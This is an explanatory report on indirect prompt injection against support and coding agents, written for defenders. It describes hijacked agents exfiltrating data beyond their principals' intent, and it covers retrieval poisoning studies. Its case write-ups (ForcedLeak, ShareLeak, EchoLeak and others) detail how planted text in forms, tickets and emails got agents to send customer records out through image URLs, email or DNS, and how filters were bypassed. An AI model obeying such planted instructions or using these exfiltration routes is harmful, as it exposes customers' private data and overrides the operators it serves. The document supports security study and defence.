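# Customer-service and coding agents that read shared knowledge bases and documentation: how untrusted content reaches them and how its effects are limited

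## What do these agents read, and why can a document give them orders?

Companies use AI agents to answer customers and write code. An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to it. Agents need to read to do their work, so a support agent searches help articles and past tickets, and a coding agent opens bug reports, source files and documentation. Outsiders can write to many of these sources. Customers write the tickets, strangers file the bug reports, and volunteers outside the company maintain the libraries whose manuals the agent consults.

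In indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a document, an agent reads the document while doing a task for somebody else, and the model follows the instruction as though its user had typed it. An agent carrying out a planted instruction, called a hijacked agent, still has all the access its owner gave it, so the attacker can use tools that were otherwise out of reach. Engineers have known of the problem since 2022 and still treat it as a risk to manage because of how language models take in text.

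### A support agent handles a refund

An online kitchenware shop might give its support agent three tools. One searches the shop's knowledge base (its store of help articles and resolved tickets), one looks up an order, and one issues a refund. In the process described in *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model emits a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The shop's software, not the model, carries out the request, then sends the model the whole conversation so far with the result added. This cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

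The text that the model reads before each step is its context window. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The window then fills up like this:

| Step | What joins the context window | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Standing instructions and descriptions of the three tools | The shop |
| Request | The complaint about the kettle, with an order number | The customer |
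| Retrieval | The model's search call, then passages on damaged goods | Staff, and past customers whose tickets are in the store |
| Lookup | The model's order call, then the price, date, address and delivery note | The shop's systems, and the customer in the delivery note |
| Refund | The model's refund call, then a confirmation | The shop's payment system |
| Reply | A message that the refund is on its way | The model |

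Retrieval is the step that picks passages from the knowledge base. Nothing drops out between one row and the next, so when the model composes the refund call, the shop's policy, the complaint, a few sentences from other people's old tickets and the delivery note are all in one run of text. Some of that is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the shop or the current customer could have written or changed. Anthropic's interface returns tool results inside a message that carries the user's role, though in a block that labels them as results.

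### A coding agent fixes a bug

In the second example, a member of the public reports that a program prints the wrong date on invoices, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles requests like this. Before the developer types anything, the window holds the model's base instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer, and the name of the current folder. Each item in this opening prompt has a role, and the roles, from highest priority to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. The developer's request goes at the end.

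The model's first tool call fetches the bug report. The report's title, a stranger's description, steps for reproducing the fault, and comments from other people all enter the context window. The model then searches the code and reads two files, one of which contains comments by an outside contributor. It runs the project's tests, and the failure log enters the window too. Finally, the model edits the code, runs the tests again, and ends its turn with a short message to the developer.

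Codex builds each new prompt by adding to the end of the old one, leaving the earlier text unchanged so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and Codex replaces the history with a condensed version only when the prompt grows past a set size. A sentence from a bug report read at the first step is therefore normally still in the prompt when the model edits files and runs commands.

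Many tools come from outside the company that built the agent. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server. The shop might keep its orders behind one server and its help articles behind another. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*), a server supplies the name, description and input format of each tool. The agent's software passes this list to the model, sends the model's calls to the server, and returns the results. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call.

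A tool's output can carry optional notes on its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but these notes don't cover who wrote it. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the protocol's maintainers, lists what was then a draft proposal from GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity labels.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model and types text meant to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read and takes no part in the conversation. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it, or someone might add a paragraph to the invoice bug report asking for an action the developer never requested. The shop's agent faces both forms because members of the public can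 also talk to it directly.

Prompt injection was reported privately, then discussed publicly, before it had an agreed name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* dates the company's warning to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wrote of a "prompt-injection attack". Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the same name that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He built on Riley Goodside's examples, in which text submitted for translation overrode the request to translate it. Willison later credited the @himbodhisattva post with coining the term (Willison, 2025).

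Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once an application retrieves documents, an attacker can reach other people's sessions remotely, and argued that processing retrieved text had become comparable to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser, including text invisible to the user. They also attacked code-completion tools through imported code, and noted that a model that retrieves documentation files is vulnerable to the same attack.

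### Why the model cannot reliably tell an order from a fact

Everything in the window reaches the model as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. A conventional model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) stress in *ASIDE* that this starting embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "refund" starts with the same embedding in the shop's instructions as in an old ticket. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to carry out a sentence or process it, which it learns to do only in training.

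Developers put special markers around each stretch of text to label its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to follow user text but use tool text only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how a model represents what it reads. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. Because only the markers varied, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect.

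The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put user-style text inside tool markers. If the markers determined how a model read the text, the classifiers should have registered tool output. Across four open models, they instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent to "user" and never more than 20 per cent to "tool". In a further experiment, planted commands that registered more strongly as user text hijacked an agent more often. All four models had between about 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the measurements may not hold for the largest commercial systems. They do offer a mechanism for what engineers had seen in practice, which is that a model can take a stranger's text for the user's because it is written like the user's.

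### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar flaw since the 1990s in programs that query databases using the language SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's entry into a line of SQL, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a name and change the query to read or destroy records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's entry separately, so the database engine treats the entry as a value and never as a command, whatever it contains.

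Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for a model interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that separating the inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

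The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further in December 2025 and warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, explains that a database engine already treats performing instructions and storing data as different operations, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These measures can make an attack less likely, but security teams will trust them too much if they expect them to fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk,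 it may be a poor use for a language model.

This is a judgement about present designs, and David C calls it very likely, not proven. Designs can change. For example, Zverev and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens so that the model could tell data from instructions at its first layer. Planted instructions then succeeded less often, but some still worked.

Labelling data perfectly would not fully solve the problem, because both agents need documents to influence what they do. Databases avoid this difficulty because a customer's surname never needs to change what a query does. The customer-service agent, however, uses the help article to decide whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, and the coding agent should follow a stranger's steps for reproducing the invoice bug. The model must follow the directions in a document that serve the user's task and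 disregard the others.

### Willison's "lethal trifecta"

What an attacker can do with a hijacked agent depends on its tools. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of that content can then have the agent fetch the data and send it out, which security engineers call exfiltration.

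The coding agent meets all three conditions in an ordinary set-up. The developer's machine holds private code and passwords, the bug report comes from a stranger, and the agent can run commands that reach the internet.

The support agent can read both private orders and untrusted tickets, but how data could leak depends on who is attacking. An attacker who is chatting with the agent as a customer can read its reply, so the only protection is a limit on which orders the lookup tool will open. An attacker who planted text in an old ticket needs another channel, because the reply goes to some later customer. Willison counts even a link offered to the user as such a channel, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The shop could also create one by accident if it added an email tool from another supplier. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that people routinely combine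 tools from several servers, so the risk lies in the whole session rather than in any single server.

If the shop limits replies to plain text without links and the developer cuts the coding agent off from the network, attackers can't steal private data by these routes. But a planted passage can still cause the support agent to refund an order that the policy does not cover, and a planted line in the bug report can still cause the coding agent to delete a file. These harms require only untrusted content and a tool that changes something, even if no private data leaves.

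Willison offered the trifecta as a test for data theft, and it is a good one, but a system that passes may still be unsafe in other ways. MCP has a separate label for destructive tools, and assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. The maintainers give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old files. The software can show the user what the agent is about to delete before it deletes anything.

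### The confused deputy

An older idea from computer security covers the refund and the deleted file as well as the theft. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file, and one customer named that file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

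No secrets leaked, and the compiler's code worked as its programmers had intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having permissions from both the company and the customer, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not let the customer use it.

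The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop gave it authority to pay out money, a stranger's ticket supplies the request, and the refund tool checks only that the agent may issue refunds. In the coding example, the developer's account has permission to delete the file, and the bug report supplies its name. The comparison fits less well when the agent uses no special authority. If a planted passage leads the support agent to give customers a swindler's telephone number, the agent has misused only their trust in the shop. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already listed fraud and manipulated answers among the dangers of such attacks.

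Hardy's remedy is also hard to apply to an agent. Tymshare's programmers could find the lines of code that wrote the statistics and the debugging output, and attach the right permission to each. An agent receives every request in the same context window, and its tool calls carry no record of which sentence prompted them. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. On that assumption, anyone who can get text into the shop's knowledge base can issue refunds, and anyone who can file a bug report can run commands on the developer's machine.

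## How does a stranger's text reach a customer-service agent?

A stranger rarely has to break into anything to put text in front of a support agent, because companies open their support channels to the public. In announcing that it would buy Fin, a maker of such agents, Salesforce (2026) listed live chat, email, WhatsApp, SMS, phone and Slack among the channels on which Fin's agent answers customers. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* gives a similar list, with the addition of online forms, for agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. Support agents also read material the company has stored, some of which was written by outsiders.

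### What a support agent reads

The kitchenware shop's agents might have these inputs:

| Input | Who can write to it | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and phone messages | Anyone who contacts the shop | At once |
| Emails to the support address | Anyone who has the address | At once, and again whenever an agent searches the mailbox |
| Web forms | Any visitor, often without an account | At once if a submission starts the agent, otherwise when an employee asks about the record |
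| Ticket attachments | The customer, or whoever made the file the customer is forwarding | With the ticket, if the software extracts the file's text |
| Customer-record fields, such as a company name or delivery note | The customer, and staff who type in what the customer told them | At each later lookup |
| Resolved tickets | Past customers and staff | When a search returns them |
| Public forum answers | Anyone who registers | When a search returns them |
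| Help articles | Staff, and suppliers whose text the staff paste in | When a search returns them |
| Shared drives | Employees, contractors and any outsider with editing rights | When a search returns them |

A document can contain text that its apparent author didn't write. A customer may forward a supplier's PDF without reading it, and an employee who turns a resolved ticket into a help article may copy a customer's sentence into it. A stranger's words can therefore end up in the help centre even if the shop lets only staff edit it.

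When an agent reads a stranger's text often determines whose access an attacker can use. A chat message goes straight to the public-facing agent, which may have only the three tools the shop gave it. A form submission may sit in a customer record for weeks until an employee asks an internal agent to go through new enquiries. The internal agent often works with an employee's access, which can cover every customer. However, the attacker has less control over this route because they have to guess what the employee will ask.

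### Messages that the agent reads at once

An attacker who talks to the agent directly can see each answer and try again. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes how simple prompt injection led an agent built with Copilot Studio to leak credit card details and book a trip for $0.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, ran a fuller test by email. In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey & Co had built with Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox, filled in missing details about the customer and forwarded each request to the right employee. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers built and attacked a replica. The replica accepted email from any address, and Zenity says McKinsey had configured the original the same way.

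The researchers' first successful attack got the agent to email them the names of its knowledge sources and tools. They then asked for one of those sources by name, a file of customer account owners, and the agent emailed back the whole file. The file in the replica had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs puts the limit at about 100 rows per attempt. Another message told the agent how to use its tool for fetching records from Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer data. The agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as fit in one email. It did all this without any employee clicking on anything or approving a step.

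The attacker could write an email, and the agent could read both the file and the customer database. The agent then sent the data out in an ordinary reply. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the records came from a Salesforce test environment, so this was a demonstration with no real victims.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. It did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reach the agent. The original messages no longer worked, but Zenity expected that other wordings would. It advised companies to list the exact addresses allowed to trigger an agent. This is easy for an internal agent but not for a shop's,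 because a shop cannot list in advance every customer who might write to it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's account sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because too many have been overhyped. The suspicion is reasonable, since most demonstrations in this field come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they demonstrate. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour shown in the replica and paid for the report, so the suspicion applies more to Zenity's warning, relayed by CX Today, that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remain open to similar attacks.

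### A form that starts an agent

A form submission can trigger an agent just as an email can. In November 2025, Capsule Security, a start-up, found a flaw in how Copilot Studio handled form submissions and named it ShareLeak. In the attack scenario, a company collects comments through a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists, and an agent processes each submission. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. Capsule's researchers wrote a comment that imitated a message in the high-priority system role.

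The agent then searched the connected SharePoint lists and emailed customer data to an outside address through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) lists names, addresses and phone numbers among the data the agent could take. The attacker needed only access to the form, not an account.

Two safeguards failed to stop the email. Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. The data-loss-prevention software, which is meant to stop confidential material leaving a company, did not react because the agent was authorised to send email and used a legitimate Outlook action.

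Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December 2025 and patched it on 15 January 2026, with no action needed from customers. It added the flaw to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 22 January, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry's description, as reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), mentions exposure of sensitive information but not forms or prompt injection. Capsule published details of how the flaw worked on 15 April.

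STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's exploitation status for the flaw as "Not Exploited". This is stronger evidence than no statement at all, but it covers only what Microsoft knew. Claw Times reported that the January patch had failed to prevent the theft. The VentureBeat report does not support this, because it describes data leaving during Capsule's testing but does not describe a leak from a patched system.

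### ForcedLeak

In the attack that Noma Security named ForcedLeak, text planted in a customer record reached the agent when an employee asked about that record. Noma, an Israeli security company, published the vulnerability on 25 September 2025 with a severity score of 9.4. It affected companies that used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, together with Web-to-Lead. Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and turns each submission into a lead, a record of a possible customer. Salesforce stores leads, along with customers and sales, in its customer relationship management (CRM) software.

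*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes Noma's research step by step. The researchers first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. It answered them, which suggested that it was not tightly restricted to its job. They then compared the fields of the Web-to-Lead form and chose Description because it allowed long text. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the limit as 42,000 characters, enough for a long set of instructions. Finally, they worked out what an employee might plausibly ask Agentforce about a new lead, because the attack depended on someone asking such a question.

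When an employee did ask, the agent retrieved the lead, and the Description field entered its context window. The agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, and queried the CRM for other records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* says that an attacker could have taken customer contact details, sales pipeline information and internal communications this way.

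Following the planted instructions, the agent put the stolen records into the address of an image on the attacker's server, so the request for the image sent the records there. Noma ran a server that logged these requests and read the data from them.

Salesforce already had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains that a web page may contact. But one domain on the list had expired. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The policy would still allow pages to contact the domain after it changed hands. Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way round the policy.

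Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain, and on 8 September it began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for everything its agents output. Both changes blocked the last step of the attack, in which the agent sent data to the attacker's server. Strangers could still fill in the form, and the agent still read what they wrote and could mistake it for an instruction. In its alert to customers, quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the list as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

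Noma showed that the chain worked, but neither Noma nor Salesforce said that anyone had used it against a customer. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. This is sensible because a lead planted before the fix could still be there, and it looks like any other record until an agent reads it.

### The same form after the fix

PipeLeak, Capsule's second finding of April 2026, began with the same Salesforce form. An outsider planted instructions in a lead, and an employee later asked an Agentforce agent to review it. According to CSO Online, the agent used one of its own tools to fetch lead records in bulk, then sent them out by email. The trusted-address list did not prevent this because it applied to web links, and the agent was allowed to send email. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the tests did not reach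 a limit on how much data the agent would send. The employee saw no sign that any data had been sent.

An attack that the employee does not see is also unlikely to lead to a complaint, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for false refunds, which the shop would find in its accounts.

Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about whether the email route was a flaw. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", since a company could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's Paz answered that an agent whose every step needs approval is "not really an agent". Capsule has a stake in the argument, because it sells software that checks an agent's tool calls and announced its first $7 million of funding on the day it published its findings. Still, many companies will leave a safeguard off if they have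 to find it and turn it on themselves, and Salesforce seems to have accepted this. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had switched on human confirmation by default when agents act by email.

Accounts from April differ on whether a fix was already in place. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes both of Capsule's findings as resolved, but according to VentureBeat's original report, Salesforce had closed the web-address route and left email open. Salesforce's later statement probably explains the difference. Even then, a confirmation step doesn't prevent the agent from reading the planted text and only limits what it can do afterward.

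In September 2026, Zenity returned to the public lead form with an attack it called SalesBleed (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The instructions again arrived through the form, and an agent followed them when it processed the record during normal business. The agent collected company names, deal sizes and other CRM fields. Zenity noted that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's record-query tool could reach.

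This time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), again in a demonstration by researchers. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data inside the name being looked up, even if no page loads. The technique got past the control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Zenity reported the bypass in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

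Within a year, three teams started from the same public form and got customer data out through an image request, an email and a DNS lookup. Each time, Salesforce's fix mainly addressed how the data got out. These fixes help, because an attacker has to get the data out somehow, but an agent with many tools offers many ways to do that, and Salesforce learned of each of these three from outsiders. A company can't simply close the form, because its purpose is to let strangers write to the company.

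Email poses the same problem for assistants that work for staff. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 3 December 2026) describes three new ways to steal data through emails that Microsoft 365 Copilot reads, a year after a similar attack called EchoLeak.

### Support tickets that a coding agent reads

Someone outside the support team may also ask an agent about a ticket. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis described an attack on a developer who used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to look through an application's support tickets. The application kept its tickets and private data in a database hosted by Supabase, and Cursor reached the database through Supabase's MCP server.

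Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the different rights that three parties had in that database. A customer could use the public support form to create a ticket and add messages to it. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but could not open the sensitive tables. Row-level security, a set of rules for which records each account may see, enforced these limits. But the developer's agent connected with a service key exempt from those rules and could run any query on any table.

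The attacker filed a support ticket that contained instructions for the agent, which read them when the developer asked to see the latest tickets. General Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that the agent could then "execute SQL unintentionally". The agent copied private data from a table that neither the customer nor the support worker could open, then wrote the data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it by reloading the page. The agent sent no email and contacted no outside server, so blocking its own web traffic would not have stopped the leak. The data got out through the database, which held both the private data and a text field that the public could read.

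A human support worker fooled by the same ticket could have revealed very little. The attack worked because the message bypassed the support worker and reached someone whose software had far more access. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity's demonstrations that summer also included Cursor connected to Jira, a tool for tracking tickets.

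Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges the risk but disputes part of General Analysis's account of it. Supabase says its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, and that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP by September 2025. It also concedes that the server in this case ran with higher privileges, so the agent was using an account that the row-level rules did not cover.

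Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested the wrapper on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing into the ticket. It still considers prompt injection its main concern in that mode, because an agent that can read private data may reveal it some other way.

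Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. A developer testing an application can use a copy with invented names instead, but the kitchenware shop can't, because its support agent has to read today's tickets and real orders to answer customers.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

A company may try to limit the damage by giving the agent that reads tickets few tools. This helps less if that agent can pass tasks to a more powerful one. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described such a case in Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support requests. By default, agents in the same team could discover one another and pass on tasks.

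AppOmni demonstrated an attack on ServiceNow's agents that it called second-order prompt injection. A user with few rights could plant text in a record and wait for a colleague with more rights to have an agent read it. That agent, though built for a harmless job, could then call on a second agent able to copy or change records or send email. The second agent worked with the rights of the colleague who had started the task, not those of the user who planted the text. The attacker needed an account, unlike the strangers who filled in Salesforce's form, and there were no known victims. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer.

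## When does a planted document get retrieved from a knowledge base?

A document in the knowledge base enters the support agent's context window only if a search returns it, whereas a customer's chat message always enters. Each search returns a handful of passages from a store that may hold thousands. An attacker who writes to the store has to get their text into that handful, often without knowing what the next customer will ask or what else the store contains.

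### How a search picks its passages

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines a search with a language model. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a paragraph or a few paragraphs long, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train the embedding model to give similar vectors to texts about similar things.

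When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the search software scores the stored passages against it. A widely used score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. If vectors had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The software then ranks the passages by score and puts the top k into the context window, where k is a number the developer chooses.

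Suppose the kitchenware shop sets k to 3, and a customer asks whether she can return a cracked kettle after 40 days. Some weeks earlier an attacker opened a ticket stating that the shop refunds breakages at any time, and the ticket is now in the store. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Passage | Score | Rank without the planted ticket | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help article on damaged goods | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
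| Planted ticket on breakages | 0.79 | – | 2 |
| Resolved ticket about a chipped pan | 0.76 | 2 | 3 |
| Help article on the 30-day return limit | 0.71 | 3 | 4 (not read) |
| Help article on delivery times | 0.44 | 4 (not read) | 5 (not read) |

To be retrieved, the planted ticket only had to score above 0.71, the third-highest genuine score. In doing so, it displaced the one article that would have contradicted it. The calculation does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

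### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted passage to work. The passage must rank among the top k results for the attacker's target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question ranks very high but gives the model no answer to copy.

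The researchers used a separate piece of text to meet each condition. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting a false answer, and checked that a model reading only those words gave that answer. Then they put the target question in front of those words. An attacker can do all this without seeing the knowledge base or querying the system under attack. The researchers planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in three public collections, and the search returned five passages per question. By default, they scored passages by q · d, without dividing by the vectors' lengths.

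Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions on Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. It did so for 99 per cent on HotpotQA (5.2 million passages) and 91 per cent on MS MARCO (8.8 million). Seven other models did so for between 88 and 97 per cent on Natural Questions.

Zou and colleagues also tested each piece of text alone. On Natural Questions, passages that only repeated the question filled every place in the results but produced the attacker's answer 3 per cent of the time. The false statements alone took about half the places and produced the attacker's answer for 69 per cent of questions. On HotpotQA, they did so for every question. A false statement on the right topic may therefore need no special wording to get retrieved.

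### Later tests on larger and more realistic collections

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the number of planted passages. The researchers planted five and the search returned five, so the model usually read only planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the search returns more planted texts than correct ones.

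In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) re-ran the attack with one planted passage per question, on 361,000 passages from Natural Questions and Wikipedia. The attacker's false answer appeared in 64.3 per cent of replies, and GPT-4 judged that 48.2 per cent of replies endorsed it. Qian's own attack, which produces more natural prose, reached 57.5 per cent on this stricter measure.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted instructions instead of false answers in 11 public collections, again with one text per question. An instruction with nothing to connect it to the question never reached the top five results. The researchers then used an automated search to find a short string of tokens to put in front of the instruction. For this, they only needed to send text to the embedding model and read back the vector. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens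 put the instruction in the top five almost every time. The search cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. Repeating the question instead, as PoisonedRAG does, succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time on one of the harder collections.

The attacker needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. A string built for one small open model got the planted text retrieved only 10 per cent of the time when the search used OpenAI's embedding model.

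The two studies' findings on collection size seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues found no link between the size of a collection and the success of the attack, but when Qian enlarged one collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the success rate fell from 59.8 to 41.5 per cent. Both results make sense if the obstacle is competition from genuine passages on the same subject. Adding passages to a collection can raise the k-th best genuine score but can't lower it, while a huge collection about other subjects provides no competition. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.82 on average where Chang and colleagues' attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. For the shop, several clear articles on refunds protect refund questions better than a large archive does, and a question that no article answers is the easiest to attack.

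These experiments mostly assume that the attacker knows the question word for word. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of the question an attacker has to guess. They used 162 long scientific queries and planted five documents for each. Documents containing two randomly chosen words from the query, about a fifth of its significant words, reached the top ten for 39.5 per cent of queries. Four words raised this to 89.5 per cent. The study did not test what a model would do with the retrieved documents. Customers ask a shop about returns in fairly predictable words, so getting a planted document retrieved is probably easier there than in a scientific archive.

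Attacks succeeded far less often in some tests. In *RAGuard* (2026), undefended systems gave the attacker's answer for 3 to 10 per cent of eligible questions on Natural Questions, though some conditions had as few as 33 such questions. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), 3 of 50 attacks succeeded on a collection of security questions and answers, partly because the changes that helped the planted text get retrieved also made it more conspicuous.

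Later work supports PoisonedRAG's basic finding that a single planted passage among millions can reach the model, but it does not support using the paper's success rate as a general estimate. Much of the newer work also used older models to write the answers, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and current models may be harder to mislead. There is less reason to expect the search itself to improve, because Chang and colleagues got their planted text retrieved almost every time with all eight embedding models they tried, including large commercial ones.

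### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, searches an employee's mailbox and the company's files and chats. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, where one email could make Copilot leak other material from its context window.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers tried to get Copilot to retrieve the same email for questions on different subjects. They did not know what an employee would ask or how Copilot's search worked, but they assumed it compared vectors. A short email would then have a single vector and match only a narrow range of questions. They therefore wrote a very long email so that the software would split it into many passages. Each passage opened with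 a different office topic, such as staff induction or leave of absence, and continued with the same instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but does not say how often.

Once retrieved, the email was in the context window beside internal files. It contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information there and send it out in the web address of an image, as in ForcedLeak. Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email because its wording seemed to address a human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser requested the image without a click from the employee, and its list of approved addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that forwarded the request to the attacker's server.

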